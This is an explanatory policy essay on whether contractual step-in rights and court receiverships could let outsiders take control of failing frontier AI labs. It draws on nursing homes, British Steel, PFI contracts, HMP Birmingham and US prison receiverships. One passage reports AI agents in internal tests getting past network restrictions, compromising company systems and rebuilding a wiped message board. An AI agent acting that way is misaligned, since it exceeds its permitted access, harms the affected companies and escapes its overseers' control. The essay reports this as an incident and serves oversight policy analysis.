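# Step-in rights and receivership as models for intervening in failing frontier AI projects

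## What it means to take control of a failing project

Step-in rights and receivership are legal arrangements that temporarily transfer control of an organisation from the people in charge to someone else. A step-in right, agreed in advance in a contract or set by statute, allows its holder to run another party's project after a defined event. In a receivership, a court or regulator appoints a receiver, who takes charge of an organisation or its assets and answers to the appointing body. Courts have put receivers in charge of prisons, and regulators do something similar with failing banks. The question here is whether such arrangements could let a third party take charge of an AI project that breaches conditions agreed in advance.

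### The five elements of a takeover

A takeover, in the broad sense that this question needs, is any transfer of operating control away from a project's managers, whether or not ownership changes. (The stock-market sense, in which one company buys another, is a different thing.) Anyone who designs one has to settle five matters:

- the trigger, meaning the event or finding that permits or requires the takeover
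- the holder of the right, who decides to use it
- the powers of the controller, the general word for whoever then takes charge
- the means by which the managers can challenge the decision
- the handback, when control returns to the original managers or passes to a permanent successor

The US rule for taking over nursing homes has all five, and its trigger is danger to people rather than debt. The eCFR's *Enforcement of Compliance for Long-Term Care Facilities with Deficiencies*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, sets out the rule. If inspectors find "immediate jeopardy" to residents' health or safety, a temporary manager can be appointed by either the state or the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the main public health insurance programmes. The manager may hire, dismiss and reassign staff, commit the home's money and change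 its procedures, but must have no ownership interest in the home and must not have worked there in the past two years. The home can appeal the finding of non-compliance but not the choice of remedy, and the takeover comes before any hearing, on as little as two days' notice. It ends when the home complies and the authorities judge it capable of staying compliant, or when they terminate its provider agreement, the contract under which the public programmes pay it.

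The rule uses financial pressure to make homes comply. A home that refuses to hand over control, or even to pay the temporary manager's salary, loses its provider agreement, and few homes could survive without one. The rule is well drafted, but officials seldom impose temporary management. *GAO highlights obstacles, benefits of nursing home temporary management sanctions*, published by McKnight's, reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, counted only 14 homes in ten states under federal temporary management between 2003 and 2008. That is very few given that 1.4 million people lived in nursing homes, according to the GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2009).

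Other takeover laws leave some of the five matters open. Under the UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025*, a minister can direct how a steel firm uses its plant. If the minister considers that the firm has disobeyed or might disobey, the minister can do anything the firm could do to secure the "continued and safe use" of the plant, including appointing officers and entering the site by force. The Act sets out a trigger, a holder and very broad powers, but no appeal procedure of its own and no end date. It is still a takeover because control changes hands, but a company seems unlikely to agree to such terms voluntarily. The trigger, holder and powers determine whether control changes hands, while challenge and handback have more to do with whether anyone would agree to the arrangement beforehand and whether it stays temporary.

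### Fines, stop orders, lost licences, nationalisation and bankruptcy

Governments have several other ways to deal with a dangerous or failing organisation, and people often run them together with takeovers.

A fine makes a breach expensive but leaves every decision with the managers. Under the nursing-home rule, officials can impose fines of up to $10,000 a day, before inflation adjustments, with or without a temporary manager. A stop order goes further by requiring managers to halt or restrict some activity, but it also leaves them in their posts. The US government's June 2026 order restricting access to two Anthropic models was of this kind.

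Revoking a licence makes an activity unlawful but does not put anyone else in charge of it. US nuclear law treats revocation and takeover as separate decisions, evidently because Congress saw that a plant might be in the wrong hands and still be needed. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, the regulator can revoke a nuclear plant's licence. If it then finds that public necessity or its own production programme requires the plant to keep operating, it can order that someone take possession of the plant and run it for as long as necessary or until a new licence takes effect. The owner must receive just compensation for the use.

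A government can take control of a company without nationalising it, as the UK did with British Steel fifteen months before taking ownership. In April 2025 the firm's Chinese owner, Jingye, was considering closing the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, and Parliament passed the steel Act at a rare Saturday sitting. AJ Bell's *British Steel could be nationalised within days; royal assent granted* notes that ministers gained power over how the firm used its assets but took no stake in it. Eurometal's *UK government takes control of British Steel* also does not call this full nationalisation, because ownership had not changed. The government nationalised the firm in July 2026. ABC News' *UK nationalizes Chinese-owned British Steel to protect nation's steelmaking capacity* (2026) describes the government as having taken "operational control" the year before, and says an independent evaluation will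 decide whether Jingye gets any compensation.

The distinction matters for AI because much of the public argument goes straight to nationalisation. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that this word obscures as much as it clarifies. The essay treats formal seizure as the most extreme of a range of controls, and argues that what matters is who has custody of the most advanced systems, who can release them and who has final authority. A takeover can change all three without any transfer of shares.

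Ordinary bankruptcy often leaves a company's managers in charge. According to the U.S. Courts' *Chapter 11*, a guide to the American procedure for reorganising a company, the debtor usually remains "in possession" and may keep running the business while creditors vote on a plan. A court can order a trustee to take over from the managers for cause, such as fraud, incompetence or gross mismanagement, but Justia's *Appointment or Election of a Case Trustee in Chapter 11* says this is rare.

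| Measure | Who appoints the person in charge | Who runs the project | Who owns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | The company, as before | Existing managers | Existing owners |
| Stop order | The company, as before | Existing managers, minus the halted activity | Existing owners |
| Loss of licence | The company, as before | Nobody, for the licensed activity | Existing owners |
| US bankruptcy (Chapter 11) | The company, unless a court orders a trustee | Usually existing managers | Existing owners, unless the plan changes this |
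| Nationalisation | The state, as owner | Whomever the state chooses | The state |
| Takeover | A court, a regulator or the holder of a contractual right | The controller | Usually existing owners, though the controller may hold their powers |

### Failing financially and failing on safety

Legislators and lenders designed most takeover law for organisations that run out of money. The powers it grants can be sweeping. When the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, becomes conservator or receiver of a bank, the *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* gives it all the rights and powers of the bank, and those of the bank's shareholders, officers and directors with respect to the bank. These powers are about as broad as anyone designing a takeover of an AI company could want, but the Act grants them over banks and is mainly concerned with whether a bank can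 meet its obligations.

Takeover is comparatively easy to arrange when a firm fails financially. The failure shows up in the accounts, though managers can hide it for a while. It mainly hurts creditors, whose contracts with the firm give them a reason to watch it and a legal basis for acting. The owners often have little left to defend by the time a controller arrives. A safety failure may have none of these features. The danger can fall on strangers who have no contract with the firm, and it may not appear in the accounts until after the harm occurs. The owners may also be doing very well and have every reason to fight a takeover.

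An AI company can mishandle its models while still meeting its financial obligations, and a trigger tied to missed payments would not then apply. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone entered agreements for computing capacity worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Commitments on that scale could eventually cause a financial failure, but a company that can make them is not one whose lenders are about to step in.

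The nursing-home rule shows that lawmakers can write a safety trigger into a takeover power and apply it to a solvent organisation. The steel Act has no insolvency test either, but Parliament passed it to keep furnaces running, whereas an AI safety clause would usually need to stop work. Whoever took charge of an AI project might have to keep some activities going while shutting others down.

### What there is to take control of

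A frontier AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training means adjusting a model on a huge body of text and other data. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) explains that training usually starts with the simple objective of predicting the next word or part of a word, and that it produces surprisingly broad abilities. Some of these can be dangerous, and developers may not foresee them. The paper therefore defines frontier AI as highly capable models that *could* have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. It also considers licences and supervisors with enforcement powers.

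Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. The weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model. Compute means the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run models.

Labs deploy models publicly by offering them through a chatbot, through an interface that other companies build into their products, or by publishing the weights. They also run models internally to write code, do research or undergo tests, and this internal use can lead to serious trouble even if the model is never released. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that act through software tools as well as producing text) in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got past network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, who draw on a brief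 by a UN scientific panel, engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. OpenAI wiped a message board that the agents had set up, but the agents built another within days of the tests restarting.

Episodes like this support the view of the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a policy research institute, that regulation should cover all of a developer's activities. Its examples include how a company protects its algorithmic secrets and whether it monitors for insiders sabotaging critical safety systems, neither of which is a property of any model. A controller who could only decide whether a product goes on sale would have no say over most of these activities.

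Step-in triggers might one day refer to a lab's safety framework, a document that sets out how the lab tests for dangerous abilities and what precautions it will take when a model crosses a stated threshold. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises the two pioneering American state laws. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act requires similar frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours. So labs already put conditions in writing, which is part of what a step-in clause needs. But each lab writes its own framework, which is why the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants federal minimum standards.

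### Between trusting the managers and switching everything off

Outsiders currently have few tools for intervening in a failing AI project. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that independent evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. The government can intervene, but ARI complained in August 2026 that the Trump administration was regularly holding back new models on criteria it had not specified. A lab in that position cannot know what would satisfy the government, and the public cannot tell whether a given intervention was justified. Writing down the conditions for intervention beforehand would help with both problems, whatever power those conditions triggered.

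The argument for takeover, unlike the argument for agreed triggers, has to explain why a stop order would not be enough. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, has the best material for this. Anyone can press the red button beside an escalator, usually with little risk. But halting a chemical plant abruptly can cause the very release the halt was meant to prevent, so trained operators have to shut it down in the right order. An AI lab may be closer to the plant. Other businesses build its models into their products, possibly in settings where safety depends on them. After a halt, someone still has to guard the weights, and agents may still be running on machines that the order did not reach.

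A stop order leaves all of this work to the existing managers. Often that is fine, since they know the systems best and may be eager to fix the problems. Replacing them during an emergency with someone who doesn't know the systems could easily make matters worse. The case for takeover as a "middle option" is therefore limited to situations where the managers will not or cannot carry out the repair, or where a total halt would itself do serious damage. Nobody has enough experience to say how common either situation would be at an AI lab.

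Some people still want a middle option. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, says in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that neither industry nor government should have full control. She proposes a technically capable public agency, backed by audits and legal liability, which would leave the managers in place. ARI goes further, proposing a residual emergency power for the government to intervene when existing standards can't handle a threat, subject to prompt court review.

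### Two borderline cases

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same commitment. If one of these embedded inspectors also had a veto over new releases, Rosenbacke and colleagues might well call that control, which they define as the ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it in time, with accountability for failing to act. But the inspector would not have taken over the project. A veto is a power to order a stop, so the inspector could keep a model off the market but could not move the weights to a safer server, replace the head of security or spend money on a repair. Those steps would still depend on the managers. Current proposals go no further than a veto, and some fall short of one. The Institute for Security and Technology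 (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan for federal law could not block a deployment, while Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse one.

A wide enough veto is hard to distinguish from control. An inspector who could block every budget and senior appointment could bargain for almost anything. Under the steel Act, a firm's officers must carry out a minister's directions or face prosecution, but a minister who steps in can act in their place. This suggests that the test for control is whether the outsider can get something done after the managers have refused to do it.

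When a board dismisses its chief executive, as OpenAI's did in 2023, the dismissal easily passes that test but is not a takeover either. The board is part of the company's own management and already had authority over the chief executive. It can act without a defined triggering event and has no duty to hand control back. Company law could still be used for a real takeover. For example, a charter could oblige the board to hand operations to a named outsider once an auditor finds a serious breach of the safety framework, and to leave the outsider in charge until the auditor certifies the repair. The directors would sign the appointment but could not choose whether to make it.

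## Step-in rights in contracts

A company could agree to a takeover in advance in its charter, but commercial contracts are a far better-tested way to do this. Under the UK's Private Finance Initiative (PFI), a public body such as a council or hospital trust hires a project company to build a facility and then run it, often for decades. The company borrows most of the money and repays it from the unitary charge, a regular fee that the public body pays for the service. England has 527 PFI contracts, according to *Navigating the risks of PFI project distress*, the government's guidance on troubled ones.

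The UK Treasury published standard terms for these contracts in *Standardisation of PFI Contracts* (2007) and its earlier editions, and then drafted terms for a revised scheme called PF2 in *Standardisation of PF2 Contracts* (2012). Both sets of terms include two step-in rights, one for the banks that lend to the project company and one for the public client. The two rights have little in common except the name. In 2007 the Treasury told clients not to amend either clause except as its notes allowed.

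### How lenders step in

Banks that finance a PFI project depend on the contract staying alive. They usually cannot sell the hospital or school to recover their money, so if the client terminates the contract because the contractor has defaulted, they may not get it all back. They therefore sign a "direct agreement" with the client, which gives them a chance to rescue the project first. Under HM Treasury's PF2 terms, it works like this:

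1. The client sends the lenders' agent a termination notice stating its grounds and a proposed date. That date must be at least 120 days away if the project is still under construction, or 90 days if it is operating.
2. Within 30 days the client lists what the contractor owes it and any other unmet obligations it knows about, so that the lenders can see what a rescue would cost.
3. If the lenders decide to step in, they give five days' notice and appoint a representative, who can be one of the banks, a receiver or someone else the client approves. The representative shares the contractor's rights under the contract. The lenders must pay the contractor's existing debts to the client by the day they step in, and debts that fall due during the notice period by the end of it.
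4. The client now deals with the representative instead of the contractor. If the project is operating, the client cannot terminate over the old breaches as long as the representative or the contractor is making all reasonable efforts to fix them. If it is still under construction, they have 12 months to finish, counted from the day the client could first have terminated for lateness. A new breach can still end the contract.
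5. The lenders can step out on 30 days' notice, which leaves the original contractor bound by the contract and revives its old penalty points. Alternatively, they can transfer the contract to a substitute. The client has 30 days to judge whether the substitute is competent and properly funded, and cannot unreasonably refuse. A transfer cancels the old grounds for termination.

The lenders can also step in without waiting for a termination notice if the contractor defaults on its loan. The parties can adjust the standard periods to suit the project.

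In some early PFI projects, lenders who stepped in had to accept liability for the contractor's obligations up to a cap. The Treasury dropped this requirement because it feared that even a capped liability would put lenders off. Under the PF2 terms, the lenders pay the debts the client has notified them of and can withdraw at any time, while the contractor remains liable for everything else. In return, the client gets an attempted rescue that it does not have to carry out itself. If the attempt fails, unpaid claims reduce the compensation the client owes on termination.

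The Treasury argues that lenders' interests are broadly aligned with the client's, because poor service leads to deductions from the fee that repays the loan. This holds for any failure that costs the project money, but a hazard that brought no deduction would give lenders little reason to act. The same would be true of an AI lab's lenders or cloud providers if they held step-in rights.

### How the client steps in

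The client's own right is meant for urgent danger and lets the public body take over some or all of the service for a short time. Under the PF2 terms, the client can act if it reasonably believes it needs to because of a serious risk to the health or safety of people or property or to the environment, to discharge a statutory duty, or because there is an emergency. Isle of Wight Council's *Project Agreement*, a contract for the island's roads, has almost the same wording for the first two grounds. The client does not have to prove a breach or wait until someone gets hurt.

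A client that plans to step in must tell the contractor in writing what it will do, why, when it will start and how long it expects to take. The contractor must then give reasonable assistance. The client is never obliged to step in. HM Treasury intends the right for serious short-term problems that the client is better placed to solve than the contractor.

Who pays for a step-in depends on who is at fault. Suppose the unitary charge is £1 million a month and the client spends £300,000 a month running the service. If the contractor is not at fault, perhaps because the danger comes from outside the project, the client still pays the full £1 million as well as the £300,000. The client also reimburses the contractor for the extra cost of helping, and must cover the contractor's direct losses if the client falls short of good industry practice. The contractor could gain financially, since it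 collects its whole fee while saving some of its running costs. The Treasury accepts the indemnity as a condition of having the right to step in.

If the contractor's breach made the step-in necessary, the client deducts its £300,000 and pays £700,000. Either way, the contractor does not have to provide the affected part of the service in the meantime. The client also keeps any right to terminate for the breach. Under the Treasury's commentary, the client should step in only after the contractor has missed the agreed deadline for fixing the breach. The model clause does not require this delay, which could matter a great deal if the danger is immediate.

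### HMP Birmingham

In 2011 the security company G4S took over Birmingham, a large and partly Victorian public prison, on a 15-year contract. The PF2 terms did not apply because the contract was to run an existing prison, but it split step-in costs in much the same way. Michael Spurr, then head of HM Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS), described what happened next to MPs in the Justice Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018). The prison improved for the first few years, then struggled from 2014 as psychoactive drugs spread. In December 2016 prisoners rioted. HMPPS moved out more than 550 people while it repaired the damage, and had filled the prison again by June 2017. By that autumn, inexperienced staff were clearly losing control.

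G4S closed a wing of 116 places in November 2017, which cost it about £150,000 a month. HMPPS issued formal improvement notices in March 2018. The resulting plan had not achieved enough by May, so HMPPS issued a further notice. In July it placed an experienced governor, Paul Newton, in its contract team so he would be ready to take over.

HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *HMP Birmingham Urgent Notification* (2018) records an unannounced inspection from 30 July to 9 August and an urgent notification on 16 August. An urgent notification is a letter from the chief inspector calling on the justice secretary to act immediately. Public Finance's *MoJ takes over control of G4S run jail* (2018) quotes the letter as describing "squalor, violence, prevalence of drugs and looming lack of control" and reports that 71% of prisoners said they felt unsafe. The government took over the prison on 20 August, the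 day the letter became public.

The letter had no legal force as a trigger. In its announcement, the Ministry of Justice relied on the contract and the Criminal Justice Act 1991. Section 88 of the Act lets the minister appoint a Crown servant as governor of a private prison, with all the director's functions. It must appear to the minister that the director has lost, or is likely to lose, effective control, and the minister must consider the appointment necessary to keep someone safe or to prevent serious damage to property. Prison officers must then follow the governor's directions, and the contractor must do all it reasonably can to help. The inspector's phrase "looming lack of control" comes close to the statutory test, but Spurr thought the step-in would have happened without the inspection. Officials had spent weeks preparing to step in.

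Newton became governor, with a stronger senior team around him. The state cut the prison's capacity by 300 places and sent in 30 experienced officers, rising to 32 by early September. G4S could not have done this alone. Spurr told the Justice Committee that G4S had five other establishments from which to borrow staff, while HMPPS had 104. Newton went "back to basics", with daily checks on the state of the cells and a drive to clear rubbish from the site. He found 81 broken windows in one Victorian wing and had them all temporarily repaired. But he was a public governor in what was still a G4S prison, and he told MPs that things happened more slowly than he would have liked.

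G4S continued to receive its fee, minus the cost of the takeover. In Parallel Parliament's *HMP Birmingham Debate* (2018), the prisons minister, Rory Stewart, said that losing 300 prisoners would itself cut the company's income, because the contract paid mostly per prison place. He explained in a written answer (Parallel Parliament, *Birmingham Prison*, 2018) that the ministry does not impose financial penalties on contractors because it could not enforce them in contract law. The ministry could recover its costs, but working them out took months, and in December the two sides were still discussing a fair charge for the displaced prisoners, the extra staff and the condition of the building.

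Stewart extended the step-in by six months in February 2019 because the prison was still in a "fragile state", according to the BBC's *HMP Birmingham*. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Birmingham Prison* (2019), he said G4S could return only when it was safe and the problems behind the step-in had been remedied and were unlikely to recur. This was a stricter test than section 88 of the Act, which requires the minister to end the appointment once it is no longer needed for safety and the governor has secured effective control.

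On 1 April 2019 the government announced that both sides had agreed to end the contract about seven years early, and that the prison would stay in the public sector instead of returning to G4S. According to the announcement, *Birmingham prison contract ended* (2019), G4S would pay a £9.9 million settlement to cover the additional cost of the step-in and some essential maintenance. Spurr had put the contract at £24 million a year, so the settlement was about two-fifths of one year's amount. Newton stayed on as governor, and G4S's staff were to move to HMPPS contracts on 1 July.

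It is harder to judge how much the takeover improved the prison. Newton told MPs in December that violence was starting to fall, and Stewart spoke in April of "good progress", but both were accountable for the result. Removing 300 prisoners would probably have made the prison easier to run under any management.

### Software escrow

The state could run Birmingham because it already ran about a hundred other prisons. A business that depends on another company's software is rarely as able to take over, and its usual contractual protection is software escrow. The supplier deposits its source code, the instructions that programmers write and edit, with an independent agent. If an event defined in the contract occurs, such as the supplier's insolvency or failure to maintain the software, the customer asks the agent to release the code. The supplier normally has a short time to object, and an arbitrator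 or expert settles any dispute. The customer can then use the code to maintain the software for its own purposes, but usually can't sell it.

The customer receives a set of files, which may be out of date. Turning them into a working program takes the right build tools, third-party components, and people who understand the code well enough to change it safely. This may be manageable if the program already runs on the customer's own machines, because the existing copy keeps working while the customer looks for engineers.

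An online service is much harder to rescue. It runs on servers the supplier owns or rents, so it stops if the supplier shuts down. To restart it, the customer would need computing capacity, up-to-date data, passwords and encryption keys, and staff who know how to fix it when something breaks. Some escrow agreements therefore include access to the supplier's cloud account and periodic tests in which the agent rebuilds the system from the deposit. Even these agreements cannot guarantee that the supplier's engineers will work for the customer.

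Escrow also leaves the supplier's managers in place. The customer gets a copy of the code, but the supplier keeps its own and can go on using it. That is fine for a customer who only wants to keep its payroll running, but it would be little use to someone trying to stop the supplier from doing something dangerous.

### Why step-in clauses go unused

Clients who hold step-in rights often decide against using them. In its guidance on troubled contracts, the PFI Centre of Excellence (2024) discusses this for subcontracts, such as a project company's agreement with the firm that maintains a hospital. If the main contract collapses, the client can often take the project company's place in the subcontract, but it must then take on whatever the project company already owes. The lenders also choose first and often have 90 days to decide, after which the client may have only about 15. The client may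 prefer to pay the subcontractor directly, though it risks not getting that money back.

A client that steps in during an emergency does not inherit debts in this way, but it needs staff who can do the work, and a council that has contracted out its road maintenance may no longer employ any. The PFI Centre of Excellence warns that taking services back after a termination requires considerably more staff and a lot of management time. A client that steps in presumably has similar needs and less time to prepare.

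Negotiation can also be cheaper than litigating a disputed termination, which can take several years and cost millions of pounds even on a small project. The Centre therefore treats termination as a last resort and sees some merit in negotiated exits. The Treasury expects the right to terminate to be enough protection against a contractor in breach, ordinarily without any step-in. A client that can threaten termination and settle has little reason to take over the work itself.

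A step-in clause that is never used could still be worthwhile if fear of it made contractors behave better. The evidence from Birmingham is mixed at best. G4S did respond to pressure before the takeover by replacing the prison's director, changing staff terms and conditions and bringing in officers from its other prisons. But it closed the wing, its most expensive concession, months before HMPPS sent any formal notice, and it also had its reputation and future contracts to protect. Some of its response to the formal notices was paperwork. One improvement plan provided for cleaners' job descriptions, but an MP on the Justice Committee pointed out that the prison had not become any cleaner.

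Under the same contract, officials also had a milder power. They could withdraw the certificates of cells unfit to live in and withhold payment if G4S did not repair them. Until 2018 they had never withdrawn a certificate. Spurr said the prison service needed the cells, because the national prison population had risen by 1,600 between May and August 2017 and the system had almost run out of room. When Neil Richards, the new head of custodial contracts, proposed withdrawing 300 certificates in spring 2018, G4S disputed whether he could. On his next visit he took six cells out of use. The threat to withdraw certificates was weak because losing the cells would have hurt the prison service as well as G4S.

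G4S may not have had much to fear from losing the contract either. When the contract ended, G4S (2019) described it as "onerous", an accounting term for a contract that costs more to fulfil than it brings in, and said it had already provided for the future losses. When Stewart announced the end of the contract, he praised G4S's "excellent prisons" elsewhere.

Evidence from one prison is not enough to establish whether step-in clauses discipline contractors in general. A proper test would compare similar contracts with and without the clause. That comparison is difficult because the Treasury's standard terms put much the same clause into contracts across the public sector.

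## Receivers appointed by courts to make institutions safe

People endangered by an institution usually have no contract that lets them step in. In the United States they can sometimes ask a judge to put someone else in charge. Courts there have appointed receivers to run prisons, jails, schools and mental health services because they kept breaking the law, although the state or city responsible for them could pay its bills. These cases are the closest precedent for taking over a solvent AI company because it is dangerous. They are also slow. Nearly four years passed in California's prisons, and just over ten in New York City's jails, between a binding order to fix the problem and the choice of an outsider with the power to fix it.

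### The power to appoint a receiver

Courts' power to appoint receivers comes from equity, the branch of law under which judges order people to do something, or stop doing it, when damages would not put things right. The Northern District of California's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law Re Appointment of Receiver* (2005) gives the history. The English Court of Chancery used receivers to look after disputed land and collect its rents, and American judges later used them to reorganise companies. When some school districts resisted integration in the 1960s and 1970s, judges put receivers in charge of schools, and in 1979 a judge put one in charge of Alabama's prisons. A receiver is an officer of the court and answers to the judge, not to the owners or the people who sued.

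In the prison cases, judges were enforcing prisoners' constitutional rights. An AI company does not owe the public the duties that a prison owes its prisoners, so a court would need to enforce some other legal duty, such as one created by a safety statute or a settlement the company had signed.

A judge cannot start by appointing a receiver. Under the Prison Litigation Reform Act, any order about prison conditions must go no further than necessary and use the least intrusive means that will correct the violation. Judges therefore try milder remedies first. They usually begin with an order to improve, often one that both sides have agreed to, and appoint experts or a monitor to check progress. If that fails, they issue more detailed orders. They can then hold officials in contempt for disobeying, which can lead to fines or jail. Receivership is more drastic still, exceeded only by closing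 the prison or releasing prisoners.

A monitor observes, reports to the judge and makes recommendations, but cannot give orders to the staff. A receiver can hire and discipline staff, change the rules, spend the budget and negotiate contracts. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit would be monitors in this sense.

To decide whether to appoint a receiver, the California court asked seven questions, and Judge Laura Taylor Swain (2025), in *Opinion and Order Regarding Appointment of a Nunez Remediation Manager*, asked the same ones about New York's jails. The first two carry the most weight:

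1. Is there grave and immediate harm, or a threat of it?
2. Have less extreme remedies failed, or would they be futile?
3. Would insisting on the existing orders bring only confrontation and delay?
4. Do the present leaders lack the ability to turn things round in a reasonable time?
5. Have they acted in bad faith?
6. Are they wasting resources?
7. Would a receiver be a relatively quick and efficient remedy?

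A record of disobedience is not enough by itself to justify a receivership. In 1999 an appeals court in Washington, DC overturned one because the trial judge had considered nothing else. But a judge does not need to find bad faith, and the California and New York judges both declined to say whether there was any. Well-meaning managers can lose control of an institution if they have shown that they cannot make it safe.

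### Medical care in California's prisons

The *Plata* case began in April 2001, when prisoners sued California over medical care in nearly all of its 33 prisons. The state settled, and a court order in June 2002 required it to introduce new medical procedures at seven prisons in 2003 and five more each year, which would have taken until about 2008. In July 2004 the court's medical experts reported that many prison doctors were seriously deficient. The state agreed to have outsiders assess the doctors, but it fell far short of the terms it had agreed to, even after the judge, Thelton Henderson, gave it more time.

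The strongest evidence came from a review of deaths. The experts and a consultant to the state looked at about 193 deaths, most of them from the year to August 2004, and judged 34 to be serious and probably preventable. The prison department sent those 34 cases to physicians at the University of California at San Diego. By the end of May 2005 the physicians had reviewed 23 and found serious errors that contributed to death in 20. One expert estimated that each prison had one or two preventable deaths a year, which would mean 33 to 66 a year across the system. Henderson adopted a figure near the top of that range, one needless death every six or seven days. The estimate was rough, but the state did not contest it.

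Officials admitted that they could not solve the problem. Kevin Carruth, the undersecretary of corrections, testified that medical care was "not the business" of his department and never would be. Four-fifths of the senior management posts in the health division were vacant. According to the department's own pay survey, its staff nurses earned 20% to 40% less than nurses in the private sector, but the state had not acted on the survey. Henderson invited officials to draft orders that would help them get past the bureaucratic obstacles, but they did not send him any.

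Henderson then considered the other options open to the Northern District of California. Contempt penalties would take time and could not supply the competence that officials said they lacked. A special master, who supervises compliance for the court, would be no more effective than the experts had been. Cutting off the department's funds would take money from the patients. Closing prisons or releasing prisoners would intrude on the state more than a receiver would. The state proposed no alternative and did not oppose a receivership.

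Henderson announced his decision on 30 June 2005 and appointed Robert Sillen as receiver on 14 February 2006, to start in April. The Northern District of California's *Order Re Interim Remedies Relating to Clinical Staffing* (2005) records that an expert advised on urgent staffing measures during the search. Henderson chose not to remove any state officials. The department kept running the prisons, while the receiver ran their medical service.

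In October 2006 the Northern District of California granted Sillen a waiver of state law on employees' salaries (*Order Granting Waiver of Law Re Employee Salaries*, 2006). An ordinary new manager would have been bound by the same pay rules as the old one, but a receiver can ask the judge to set such rules aside. In an institution that cannot recruit competent doctors and nurses, this may matter more than the power to dismiss bad ones.

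Henderson replaced Sillen with J. Clark Kelso, a law professor, in January 2008. By that autumn the receivership was in a dispute with the state over money. In the California Attorney General's *Redacted Opposition to Motion for Order Adjudging Defendants in Contempt*, state lawyers opposed a motion to punish officials for failing to fund the receiver's projects. Medical care had already cost more than $1 billion a year before the takeover, and the receiver, who controlled the medical service but not the state treasury, wanted to do more than the state was willing to pay for.

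The receiver also could not decide how many people California imprisoned. The Prison Law Office's *Plata v. Newsom*, a case summary by the prisoners' lawyers, explains that a panel of three federal judges found in 2009 that overcrowding was the main cause of the unconstitutional care. The panel ordered the state to reduce overcrowding, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in 2011. The prison population has fallen from about 160,000 in 2006 to about 86,000. The receiver and the department began renovating or building clinics at every prison in 2012, and a new facility with more than 1,000 inpatient beds opened in 2013.

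Prisoners probably get better care as a result, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the receiver, because the number of prisoners also fell sharply during the takeover, as it did at HMP Birmingham. The Prison Law Office describes progress in terms of clinics, crowding and prisons handed back, none of which shows how many deaths the receivership prevented.

In March 2015 the court told the receiver to consider returning medical care to the state one prison at a time. By October 2026 he had returned it at all but three prisons, though he kept authority over statewide medical matters. Henderson had called the receivership temporary, but it is now in its twenty-first year. Henderson had some reason to be cautious about returning control, because he had seen for himself how badly the state let medical care at San Quentin deteriorate after an earlier lawsuit had improved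 it. Returning one prison at a time lets the court check whether the state can maintain the standard before it gives up control everywhere.

### Rikers Island

New York City's jails, most of them on Rikers Island, had a monitor for ten years before anyone took control. The case, *Nunez*, began with detainees' claims that officers had used excessive force. In October 2015 the city signed a settlement with hundreds of provisions and accepted a monitor, Steve Martin. Over the next nine years his team filed more than 50 reports and made more than 700 recommendations. Judge Swain added three remedial orders and an "action plan", all with the city's consent.

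Martin's team could visit the jails, watch thousands of videos and speak to staff in confidence, but it could not make an officer lock a door or stay at a post. As early as 2018 Martin warned that the pace of reform would become "intolerable". Successive commissioners launched plans, dropped them and started again. By November 2024 officers were using force at a higher rate than in 2015, when the city agreed that the rate was unconstitutional.

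Swain was slow to escalate partly because the department kept giving her reason to expect improvement. In March 2023 she refused to hold it in contempt for failing to track new arrivals, because it had made substantial progress on that problem and she did not want to undercut its wider effort. Two months later Martin reported five deaths and serious injuries that raised doubts about whether the department was giving him timely and accurate information. That November the department opened a housing unit without telling him, although it had a duty to inform him. He heard about it from an anonymous source, and the department closed the unit within a day.

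The prisoners' lawyers and the federal government asked for a receiver the same month. The city then got a long extension so that a new commissioner, Lynelle Maginley-Liddie, could shape its reply, and the two sides did not finish their written arguments until August 2024. In November Swain found the city in contempt of 18 provisions. The city had opposed the motion but barely disputed the facts.

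Swain didn't think fines or jailing officials would fix the jails. Taxpayers would pay the fines, and the city had already paid $37.2 million in claims against the department in the 2022 fiscal year without changing its conduct. The city proposed making Maginley-Liddie a "compliance director" whom only the court could remove. Gary Raney, who does a similar job in Miami-Dade's jails, supported the plan, but the city had hired him as a consultant the month before. Swain acknowledged Maginley-Liddie's progress but rejected the plan because Maginley-Liddie would still report to the mayor on ordinary business and have the rest of the department to run.

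In May 2025 Swain decided to appoint an independent "remediation manager" instead. She described the manager's powers as commensurate with a receiver's, though Law360 reported that she had stopped short of appointing one, and the role is narrower than the one the prisoners' lawyers had requested. On matters covered by the 18 provisions, the manager has all the commissioner's relevant powers, including those over policy, discipline, hiring and staff deployment. The manager cannot sign or cancel union contracts but can decide what the department should seek in negotiations, and can ask the court to waive laws or contract terms that get in the way. The commissioner keeps responsibility for everything else, and if the two disagree about who is in charge of something, the manager decides.

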